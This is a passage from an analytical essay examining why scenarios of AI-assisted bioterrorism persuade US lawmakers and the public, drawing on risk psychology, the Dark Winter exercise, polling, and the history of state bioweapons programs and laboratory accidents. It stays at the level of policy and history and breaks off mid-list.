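The AI Action Plan in July went further than Biden had by calling for enforcement of the screening requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security) says this was one of the center's main recommendations, which suggests some influence from biosecurity specialists. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, also lobbied for strong screening. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*,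 praised Trump's order for an approach that "puts America First". He wrote two months after the order and two weeks before the plan, so his paper cannot have prompted the order and probably came too late to shape the plan.

In August 2026, *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the revised framework still had not appeared, more than a year after its deadline. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. Former officials said that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. The replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

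The former officials spoke anonymously, and people who worked on a policy may overestimate the staff it needs. But the cuts went beyond one team. The White House removed everyone from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending had peaked in 2024 and that the administration was proposing further cuts. A White House official replied that the administration was strengthening Biden's screening policy, which the official called inadequate despite the staff who had worked on it.

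According to the Inquirer, administration officials began to accept government checks on unreleased AI models in the spring of 2026, after new models proved able to hack into computer networks. Biology was not what changed their minds, but it received more attention afterward, including in briefings by OpenAI for the White House and half a dozen agencies.

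## Why engineered-pandemic scenarios persuade lawmakers and the public

By 2025, presidents of both parties had addressed AI-assisted bioweapons in federal policy, although nobody was known to have used AI to start an epidemic. Psychological experiments suggest why such a scenario would persuade people, but the experiments did not test warnings about AI. The scenario also has political advantages over other AI dangers, though the evidence that these advantages persuaded anyone is circumstantial. Pollsters have asked the public directly, but the wording of their questions makes it hard to tell what people think about bioweapons in particular.

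### Dread, memory and probability

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar or deadly they seemed. Ratings of many of these qualities were correlated, and Slovic described two groups of them as "dread" and "unknown risk". Hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal scored high on dread, while new and invisible hazards scored high on unknown risk. People wanted stricter regulation of hazards that evoked more dread.

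An engineered pandemic would presumably score high on both. But so would an AI system that escaped human control, so dread does not explain why people who warn about AI often choose bioterrorism as their example. Dread better explains why either danger might get more attention than biased hiring software.

Memory may explain the choice of bioterrorism as an example, because people judge a danger to be more common when they can easily recall a case of it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that more people carry earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that the number falls as memories fade. Every legislator in 2023 remembered COVID-19, and some remembered the anthrax letters of 2001, two of which went to senators, but none had a memory of an AI system taking over.

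Still, memory can't be the whole explanation. Sunstein quotes an October 2, 2001, newspaper article about Americans rushing to get an antibiotic against anthrax, published two days before officials announced the first case. And when YouGov (2025) asked Americans for up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war and 26 percent chose a pandemic, even though they had recently lived through one.

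Fear can also stop people from weighing how likely a harm is. Sunstein calls this probability neglect and cites experiments with electric shocks and arsenic as evidence. At the extreme, someone treats a 1 percent chance of disaster almost like a 99 percent chance. He argues that when many voters react this way, they demand laws against unlikely dangers, and governments may supply them. He does not claim that people ignore probability altogether, and he expects them to pay more attention to it when they can see what a precaution costs. Most voters would not directly see the cost of rules for AI developers, which makes neglect more plausible in this case.

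### Why details make a story convincing

A detailed forecast can't be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, because each added detail is another way to be wrong. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge the detailed forecast to be more likely, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times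 as high, even though the second forecast required an invasion as well as a suspension.

Adding a motive can make an event seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had "killed one of his employees", 23 percent of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding added that he had done it to keep the employee from talking to the police, 50 percent did. Bioterrorism scenarios often include a motive too, such as a cult's wish to end the world. This may make an attack seem likelier, even though it excludes every attacker with a different motive.

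Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it more natural to judge how likely an outcome is if its cause occurs, and that this judgment then raises their estimate of the chance that both will occur. Someone who reads the *Overview*'s story about a leaked model may judge how easily an extremist group could cause a plague with such a model, and give little thought to whether the group would ever get the model.

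Suppose a story needs five things to happen. Someone decides to start a pandemic, gets past a chatbot's safeguards, makes a virus and releases it, and the outbreak then spreads faster than the response can contain it. If each step has a 50 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A reader who thinks each step is as likely as not could easily conclude that the whole story is too.

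This arithmetic can also support the warnings. Real steps are rarely independent, because a person skilled enough for one is more likely to manage the next, which raises the combined chance. There may also be more than one attempt. If each had a 3 percent chance of success, 23 independent attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the number of steps, which is why the *Overview* concentrates on the number of possible attackers.

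Scenarios also tend to describe plans that work, because a writer can present a successful attack as a single chain of events. An attack can fail in many ways, each fairly unlikely and dull. In the Boston laboratory trial, for example, novices failed because they chose the wrong DNA sequences or couldn't measure small amounts of liquid.

Some AI-safety writers know the problem well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explains the Istanbul result in *Conjunction Fallacy* and asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction. He also answers the common objection that people may read "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion. Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so nothing suggested that reading.

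The experiments are good evidence about how people judge stories in general, and the Istanbul one suggests that expertise offers little protection. But the forecasters in Istanbul still gave the detailed story a probability of less than half a percent. An effect of that size could make a remote danger seem somewhat more likely, but it wouldn't be enough to convince a senator that disaster was two years away.

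### Dark Winter

American officials took up a bioterrorism scenario long before chatbots existed. In the late 1990s, some scientists and security specialists thought the United States was dangerously exposed to a biological attack. They had trouble convincing the government, according to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, because defense strategists did not think of disease as a security problem and nobody had ever carried out a mass biological attack. The specialists responded with Dark Winter, an exercise in which former officials had to manage such an attack.

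The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base on June 22 and 23, 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the directors of the CIA and the FBI, jobs they had once held, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Reporters from *The New York Times*, NBC, CBS and the BBC also took part. The organizers' account, *Dark Winter* from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists 14 participants and 60 observers, but Lakoff counts 12 role players and more than a hundred observers.

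The players learned that someone had released smallpox in secret. In 13 days of game time, the disease reached 25 states and 15 other countries, and the vaccine began to run out. Near the end there were about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Video clips of news reports showed graphic images of dying Americans. Lakoff writes that the design left the players no decision that could have averted disaster.

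Much of the severity came from the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. By Lakoff's account, the designers studied 34 European outbreaks and based their scenario on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed a rate of three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001). If the disease spread unchecked from the 100 initial cases in their model, a rate of three would produce 2,700 new cases in the third round of infection, and a rate of ten would produce 100,000, or 37 times as many.

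Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication program, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, and that it was "totally unrealistic" to assume doctors would fail to isolate the sick. The organizers pointed to European data in which one patient could infect 10 to 20 others, and noted that people now travel more and have lost their immunity. One traveler returning to Poland in 1963 started an outbreak in which 99 other people fell ill. In another model, described in HealthDay's *Predicting a Potential Terrorist Threat*, the first patients infected up to 12 people each, and the number fell to six once health authorities responded. Ten was therefore a defensible figure for the first patients, but much harder to defend for later generations of cases.

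The designers borrowed the epidemiology of the Yugoslav outbreak but ignored the social conditions in which it developed, according to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006).

The Dark Winter exercise was persuasive. Its organizers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, leaders of Congress, and Tom Ridge, who became the first secretary of homeland security. After watching the video, a committee chairman said he felt as if he had been "in the middle of a movie". Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, referred to the exercise several times. The government later planned voluntary smallpox vaccinations for up to 10.5 million people. According to *Scientific American*, it based the plan partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. The number of people vaccinated was much closer to the 40,000 that Lane recommended.

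It is unclear how much of this was due to Dark Winter, because the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters followed within four months and would have increased biodefense spending anyway. The exercise probably influenced how officials imagined the next attack.

A few years later, Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today" for reasons unrelated to AI, as Issues in Science and Technology reported. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, argued that others had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the danger. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) summarizes his case. He put part of the blame on the word "bioterrorism". People had begun to use it for attacks by governments as well as by terrorists, which led them to credit terrorists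 with abilities that only governments had. People who warn about AI can make a similar mistake when they cite what scientists have done with design tools as evidence of what novices could do with a chatbot.

Some of the same people and institutions later joined the debate about AI. Tom Inglesby, one of Dark Winter's principal designers, advised the Senate on AI and biology in 2023. His center endorsed Markey and Budd's bill that year, as did the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn had co-founded. They had long experience with the subject and with presenting it to officials. Lentzos and colleagues cite Dark Winter and a 2021 exercise about a genetically engineered mpox virus as examples of experts' habit of planning around worst cases.

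Dark Winter revealed a real vaccine shortage, even if it exaggerated how fast the disease would spread. The exercise assumed a supply of 12 million doses, which was at the upper end of estimates of what the country actually had, and manufacturers would have needed at least two years to produce more.

### Political fit

Legislators can take the bioterrorism example seriously while accepting fewer unfamiliar assumptions than most warnings about advanced AI require. The attacker is human, so they do not have to believe that a machine could have its own aims, or that anyone will ever build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The government also already has departments that deal with biological threats. Biden's executive order could assign work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the White House science office, but no long-established agency deals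 with AI systems that escape control.

Lawmakers can also treat an engineered pandemic as a national-security issue. At the July 2023 hearing, according to the transcript Hendrix published, Josh Hawley listed his priorities for AI laws as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security". His own nightmare was a handful of corporations with the power of governments. A senator with that fear and a senator who trusts the industry can both vote to keep bioweapons from terrorists without changing their minds about the companies.

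Markey and Budd's bill had support from both parties, as did the Romney letter. Gross (2025), in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, describes the Biden and Trump administrations' strategies as similar. Screening of DNA orders continued after the change of president, but the duty to report on AI models ended.

All this is consistent with the political explanation but doesn't establish it. Hawley told the same hearing that he and Blumenthal had written the first bipartisan Senate bill on AI safeguards, which would let Americans sue AI companies. Bipartisan agreement therefore wasn't limited to bioweapons. People also didn't need a human villain to be alarmed. Blumenthal said the out-of-control machine that gripped his constituents might create viruses simply by mistake.

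By April 2026, lawmakers could also discuss the end of humanity without mentioning biology. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), which does not mention biological weapons, describes a House roundtable at which members of both parties worried about deepfake pornography, energy use, military AI and a new model's ability to hack banks. A Republican asked whether people were "engineering our own destruction".

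The example has also had only modest legislative success. Congress took no action on Markey and Budd's bill, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Lawmakers seem more willing to name the danger than to pass laws about it. Political fit may explain why the example keeps appearing in bills, but their fate depends on other interests.

### What polls show

To measure the appeal of the bioweapons example, pollsters would ask people to rank several AI dangers, with bioweapons as a separate choice. The questions below are less specific.

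The AI Policy Institute announced its founding in August 2023 with a YouGov poll. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reports that 83 percent of voters believed AI could "accidentally" cause a catastrophe, a wording that excludes terrorism. Two years later, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked about weapons and blackmail together in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*. YouGov (2026) asked people how they felt about advances in AI, but the answers don't show which danger they had in mind.

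| Poll | Sponsor | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, voters | AI Policy Institute | Whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe | 83% said it could |
| August 2025, 1,128 adults | YouGov | Likeliest causes of human extinction, up to three | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% |
| September 2025, 2,000 adults | Demand Progress | Dangerous uses of AI, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users" | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |
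| March and April 2026, 1,099 adults | YouGov | Feelings about advances in AI, any number | 54% cautious, 47% concerned |

Demand Progress asked whether people "could" use AI in this way, so someone who feared only blackmail would have answered yes, as would someone who thought the weapons possible but very unlikely. The 63 percent is best read as a sign that most adults find some dangerous use of AI believable once a pollster suggests it.

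In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about government tests of unreleased models. It told them the tests would check whether the models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". Because bioweapons were only one of the dangers listed, even a large majority for such tests would not show that bioweapons had persuaded people. The institute describes its work as independent and says it checked whether preferences held when the wording changed, which is a useful precaution.

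An earlier release, the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, states more openly that the institute's purpose is to "advocate for ethical oversight of AI". That poll had 1,114 respondents but a margin of error of 5.1 points, about what a simple random sample of 370 people would give. Advocacy groups choose the questions in their polls, though the polls can still be honest.

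There are also signs that most people rarely think about this risk. In August 2025, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Gross that most Americans were not paying attention to it. This was his opinion, not a survey result, and his organization exists to make people more aware of such dangers. A forum post, *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, similarly says that AI's biological risks have drawn less public attention than misinformation, bias and automation, and that the public is optimistic about what AI will do for biosecurity.

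OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained in July 2025 that "the world is not taking us seriously" about the danger. Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, told Gross he feared that governments would not act until an attack caused pain "on a massive scale". Both remarks suggest that the scenario does not always persuade people.

The polls and these impressions can both be right if people agree that the danger is real when someone else raises it but seldom raise it themselves. If so, the example has probably influenced officials more than voters. Officials heard it in hearings and private briefings, one of which included a box of test tubes.

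An experiment could test this better than more polls of the same kind. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about bioterrorism, loss of control or lost jobs, then ask everyone the same question about regulation. They could also repeat the Istanbul study by asking one group to estimate the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people by 2030, and another the chance of such a pandemic caused by a terrorist with a chatbot. A higher estimate from the second group would suggest that the added details made the scenario more persuasive. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would also help, by showing whether they changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could check this because its previous wave included 1,241 of the 1,320 adults it surveyed that summer.

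### When a vivid example is accurate

A frightening story may be true. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating how likely it is.

Vivid examples can also keep people from underestimating a risk. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, even though the danger is the same. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, concludes that easily recalled examples "can be the solution, not the problem", because people protect themselves when reminded of what has gone wrong elsewhere. By this reasoning, COVID-19 may have left legislators with a more accurate view of pandemics than they had in 2019.

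Sunstein makes an exception to his criticism for cases in which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, people might do well to focus on the worst outcome. AI-assisted bioterrorism is close to such a case, since the low and high estimates in Parry and colleagues' survey differ 200-fold. But other AI dangers are at least as hard to estimate, so this uncertainty is a reason to take worst cases seriously in general, not to put bioterrorism first.

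Lawmakers can also become concerned by calculating the expected harm. In Righetti's model, an advance in AI could lead to thousands of expected deaths a year even though an epidemic in any one year would remain unlikely. Senators would worry whether they multiplied the chance of an epidemic by its harm or ignored the chance altogether. One way to tell which they did is to see whether they respond to new evidence about the probability.

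Some lawmakers in Congress and California were plainly thinking about how much AI adds to the risk. Markey and Budd wanted the government to assess the risk before doing anything else, and SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could already find. But the four senators behind the Romney letter cited the MIT exercise and left out RAND's finding that AI had given no advantage, so they seem to have been collecting support for a conclusion they had already reached.

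D. A. Henderson, who led the World Health Organization's eradication of smallpox, argued in 1999 for preparing for a bioterrorist attack. "The likelihood of an attack is small," he said, but it would be "a real catastrophe". Admitting the low odds did little to weaken his case, because better hospitals and disease surveillance also help in natural epidemics. Licensing AI models would do much less good if the attack never came, so people who use bioterrorism to argue for licensing need a sound estimate of its likelihood more than Henderson did.

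## Lone attackers, state programs and laboratory accidents

In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that some governments still run bioweapons programs, but they write that "a more significant risk may come from non-state actors", such as Aum Shinrikyo, ISIS and "simply disturbed individuals". The only reason they give is that they expect AI and biotechnology to soon spread the tools and knowledge needed for an attack.

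Other warnings feature similar attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also uses Aum as its model, describing it as a group with "limited expertise". Its list of weapons that rival states might develop with AI includes drones and cyberweapons but no biological weapons. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's worry that Claude Opus 4 might help "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh". McVeigh, a former soldier with no background in biology, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a truck bomb.

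The attackers in these examples are cults, terrorists and disturbed or untrained individuals, but governments and laboratory accidents have caused nearly all the known deaths in modern times from biological attacks and escaped pathogens.

### The record

The bioterrorist attack with the most victims in American history made 751 people ill and killed none. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, hoping to keep residents from voting in a county election. Many warnings also describe attacks by cults, but this cult wanted to win an election rather than kill on a large scale.

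Aum Shinrikyo did want mass death, and it tried biological as well as chemical weapons. Yassif, Korol and Kane write in a Nuclear Threat Initiative collection (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*) that the cult attempted several large-scale biological attacks in the 1990s and that all of them failed. The *Overview*'s section on bioterrorism names Aum without mentioning these failures. It also says the cult's sarin attack left 5,800 people "seriously injured", whereas Transformer puts the number of severe injuries at 50, so most of the thousands who sought help were probably not badly hurt.

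The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a government expert with authorized access to the pathogen, acting alone, carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

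Governments have done much more with biological weapons than terrorists have. A study cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection examined the 44 countries suspected of pursuing bioweapons since 1915 and found that 23 had or probably had a program, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. During the Second World War, Japan's army spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians, killing thousands at the least.

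The Soviet Union had the largest program. Its nonmilitary part alone had 47 facilities, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of a book about such programs, cites a press report that the country made "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria even after signing the 1972 treaty against bioweapons. The report described a defector's claims, so the exact quantities are uncertain. Nabi points out that the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war.

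In its recent annual reports on arms control, the State Department judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs. It raises concerns about China and Iran but does not conclude that they have such programs, although Nabi lists all four as countries whose programs the US government acknowledges. Outsiders have both overestimated and underestimated such efforts. Nearly half of the 44 countries suspected of having a program apparently never had one, while the Soviet Union hid an enormous program that violated a treaty it had signed.

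Dangerous pathogens can also escape from laboratories by accident. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, was Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, whose darkroom was one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, says in a 2025 biosecurity report that the laboratory was hurrying to finish its research before it closed, and that World Health Organization inspectors had already warned that conditions there were unsafe. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed 66 people, about 13 times as many as the anthrax letters killed in 2001.

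Whether an accident also caused Covid-19 is unresolved. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June an expert group advising the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favored a spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied information the group had requested. The answer greatly affects any comparison of the dangers. Apart from Covid-19, the two best-known accidents killed 67 people between them. If a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, that accident killed far more people than all known bioterrorist attacks combined.

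### Why well-funded programs struggled

Amesh Adalja, a physician who lectures on biological threats, used to tell audiences that bioweapons were fairly easy to make, though harder than some drugs. Someone would almost always ask why nobody had carried out a large attack, and he had no answer that satisfied him (Adalja, 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). He found a better answer in the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the George Mason University scholar who was skeptical of the drug-discovery experiment.

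In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that gathering information and experts is not enough, because success also depends on how a program organizes its people. Her 2014 book with the same main title compares five programs, using interviews with American and Soviet weapons scientists for the two largest.

| Program | Duration | Spending | Result, in her account |
|---|---|---|---|
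| Soviet Union | About 60 years | An estimated $35 billion | Several known pathogens turned into weapons; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

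Her main explanation is tacit knowledge. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes how the Soviet Union staffed a new laboratory in the 1970s with leading virologists, who still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from scientists at another facility. American scientists, who had started without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades to learn enough.

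Her colleague Kathleen Vogel found the same difficulty in ordinary science when she studied the synthesis of poliovirus in a New York laboratory in the early 2000s. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning one technique, which schools teach and nobody considers secret. He eventually mastered it but could not make it work back home.

Physics has similar cases. During the Cold War, Western scientists needed sapphire for laser research but thought Soviet measurements of its quality were too good to be true. Later, a Russian visitor to a British laboratory showed his hosts the trick of greasing a thread with oil from his skin. They needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results. The demonstration taught them a technique and also convinced them that the result was possible, and so worth a year of failed attempts.

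Secrecy makes this work harder. A covert program divides its staff into groups that are not allowed to talk to one another, so a person with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it. Its leaders also tend to value loyalty over competence, as when South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

Aum is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between chemical and biological weapons. The same cult, with the same leader, money and need for secrecy, made a chemical weapon but failed to make a biological one. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the biological weapon was harder to make, because different people worked on each, and Ouagrham-Gormley says that those in the biological program had almost no relevant training.

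But "failure" means different things to an army and a terrorist. An army wants a weapon that it can store, deliver and aim, and most of the programs in the table worked on agents that do not spread from person to person. Someone hoping to start a pandemic would not need an arsenal, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. Such an attacker could skip much of the work that these programs failed at, but would have to find a virus that could cause a pandemic. The Soviet program also looks like a failure mainly in comparison with its ambitions, and a terrorist group that achieved a tiny fraction of its results would be extremely dangerous.

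### The argument over worst cases

In their 2024 article, Lentzos and colleagues use this history to criticize warnings about AI. Biological weapons range from poison in the mail to modified pathogens that might kill millions, but experts and officials tend to plan for the deadly end of the range, as in the Dark Winter exercise. Terror
attacks so far have been at the simple end. They also argue that several important scientific advances of the past two decades have not been used in weapons, and that claims that such weapons are cheap and easy to make give a "distorted and even apocalyptic picture of the threat".

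The article and Ouagrham-Gormley's book are better treated as one argument than as independent sources. Several of the article's statements appear almost word for word in her book, including the statement that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if bioweapons were simple.

One of her interviews illustrates this best. Soon after the anthrax letters, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and in the end he conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted in the same way, which suggests that even specialists judge the whole task by the parts they find easy.

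She thinks exaggerating the threat does harm. The United States spent more than $60 billion on biodefense after 2001, mostly to guard against terrorists, though she considers natural outbreaks much more likely. She also thinks the belief that bioweapons are easy to make helps Russia spread false stories about American weapons laboratories in Ukraine, including one about a weapon that would infect only Russians. The spending may have been less wasteful than she suggests, because some defenses against an attack also help in a natural outbreak.

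The obvious reply is that past programs failed because expertise was scarce, and AI might supply it. Nabi overstates this when he says that the knowledge needed to develop a bioweapon has already "collapsed" as a barrier. The March 2025 National Academies report he cites found that design tools could not yet create a self-replicating pathogen from scratch, and the Boston laboratory trial, reported in the same month as his article, found no clear advantage for novices with AI. But he is right that a new technology may remove a barrier that held for decades.

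Ouagrham-Gormley compares AI with the centrifuges that Libya bought for its nuclear program, which inspectors found still in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a centrifuge, can answer questions for as long as the user keeps asking. Her own interviews also suggest that teaching matters a great deal, since the Soviet scientists with teachers needed about five years and the Americans without them needed about twenty. The two programs differed in many other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to teaching, but an AI system that could do even part of a teacher's job might shorten the process considerably.

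Whether it can depends partly on the nature of tacit knowledge. Her interviewer suggested an automated laboratory assistant that could assess by sight whether the cells in a dish were healthy. She doubted that a machine could ever make that kind of judgment without a person involved. Later evidence from the virology troubleshooting test and the Boston trial does not settle the question.

The rarity of past attacks is weak evidence about the future. If the true chance of a bioterrorist epidemic were 0.15 percent a year, the probability of fifty years without one would be about 93 percent. If the chance were 1 percent a year, nearly seven times as high, that probability would still be about 61 percent. Fifty years without an epidemic are therefore only about one and a half times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. The four years since ChatGPT's release provide almost no evidence,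 because the probability of four years without an epidemic is 99 percent at the lower rate and 96 percent at the higher one.

Case studies are more informative than a count of attacks because they show what went wrong. But Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that history contains fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held people back. Research on AI also goes out of date quickly. A participant in a Washington meeting in June 2025 complained that studies influencing policy that year had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

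### Who gains most from AI

More than 50 experts attended that meeting, and many distinguished between AI that spreads existing abilities to more people and AI that extends what skilled people can do. The Federation of American Scientists expects any danger to come from both, though it calls many of the most serious possibilities speculative.

AI increases the danger only when it enables someone to do something they could not have done otherwise. That excludes experts who could already make a given pathogen, even if a chatbot saves them a lot of time, and beginners who would fail even with help. It leaves people who know some biology but lack a particular skill. This group could be large, because expertise with one organism does not transfer easily to another. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes between novices, trained biologists and former weapons scientists,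 and thinks novices have so much to learn that they might never succeed.

As models improve, people with less training should move into this middle group. That could eventually justify the warnings about novices, but for now the scientist with a grudge is a more plausible attacker than someone like McVeigh. Even so, few people have both the skill and the wish to kill. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine, and almost none of these people attack anyone.

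Organized groups have the most to gain from being able to consult AI in secret. Aum could not advertise for a microbiologist or ask a university for advice without risking exposure, and every person it recruited might have gone to the police. A chatbot could advise such a group in place of an outside consultant, and several AI agents might replace specialists it could not safely recruit. This would weaken one of the barriers that Ouagrham-Gormley emphasizes most. It would not fix a group's bad management, and a company that monitors its chatbot might notice the questions unless the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

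Little is known about how many such groups exist. Yassif, Korol and Kane quote an estimate that the world once had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups, including some that wanted to annihilate humanity, and think it fair to assume that some would use biology if they could. But Aum is the only example they describe, and a group can believe that the world will end without trying to end it.

Governments already have money, laboratories and trained staff, so AI would help them least with basic tasks and perhaps most with advanced ones. They also have the least reason to start a pandemic, because it would kill their own citizens. The Hoover Institution describes more limited uses that might appeal to them, such as assassinating opponents or arming a proxy. A contagious weapon could still escape during research or spread further than its makers intended. State programs could therefore cause a pandemic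 by accident, a danger that warnings about terrorists do not cover.

### What each attacker implies for policy

The choice of attacker largely determines which remedy seems sensible.

| Cause of harm | Main remedy | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with a chatbot | Limits on what chatbots answer and who may use them | Open-weight models and people who need no help |
| A trained insider | Checks on staff who work with dangerous pathogens | Experts who work elsewhere |
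| A government | Treaty verification and penalties | Programs hidden inside legitimate research |
| An accident | Laboratory inspections and safety rules | Deliberate attacks from outside laboratories |

Only the first of these remedies is mainly about AI companies. People who worry about AI naturally write about the attacker those companies could stop, and the American laws and bills that mention bioweapons mostly regulate developers for the same reason. This division of labor is reasonable, but lawmakers would be wrong to conclude that limits on chatbots would deal with most of the biological danger. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with humanity's survival, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has "nothing to do with AI".

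Limits on chatbots would not have stopped the anthrax letters. If the FBI identified the right man, he already had everything a chatbot is supposed to provide. Checks on staff might have helped, but they are hard to design because such attackers are so rare. A test that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a hundred would flag about 100 of each year's 10,000 new doctoral graduates, and in most years none of them would be an attacker. Checking only people who handle the most dangerous pathogens would produce fewer false alarms.

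Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend making bioweapons unattractive to governments instead of trying to make them unobtainable. A state has less to gain from these weapons if it expects others to detect its program, prove who was responsible for an attack and impose penalties. States now have little to fear, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for monitoring or enforcement, and the same laboratory can be used for medicine or war. In a separate essay for the collection, Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that governments can deter attackers by claiming that good defenses would make an attack futile, because defenses are generally weak and a policy that relies on them could draw attention to the weakness. She would instead emphasize how much these weapons cost and how little past programs got in return, which is a very different message from the usual warning about AI.

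Accidents require the least speculation about motives. Inspectors had told the laboratory that it was unsafe before Parker died, and a regulator with the power to close it immediately might have saved her. AI could make such powers more important by helping more laboratories take on work with dangerous pathogens, even if everyone involved has good intentions. The biological weapons clause in California's SB 53 would not cover an AI-assisted accident like this, because no one would have made a weapon. Markey and Budd's 2023 bill would have had the government study the possibility, because the study was to cover whether AI could help people develop dangerous pathogens "intentionally or not".

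## Pandemics as a comparison and pandemics as a cause of extinction

Terrorists, governments and careless laboratory workers are all human. Some warnings about AI describe a pandemic with no human attacker, and others mention pandemics only to convey how serious AI is. In warnings about extinction, a pandemic can have any of three roles:

- Comparison: a speaker argues that AI deserves the kind of attention that pandemics get.
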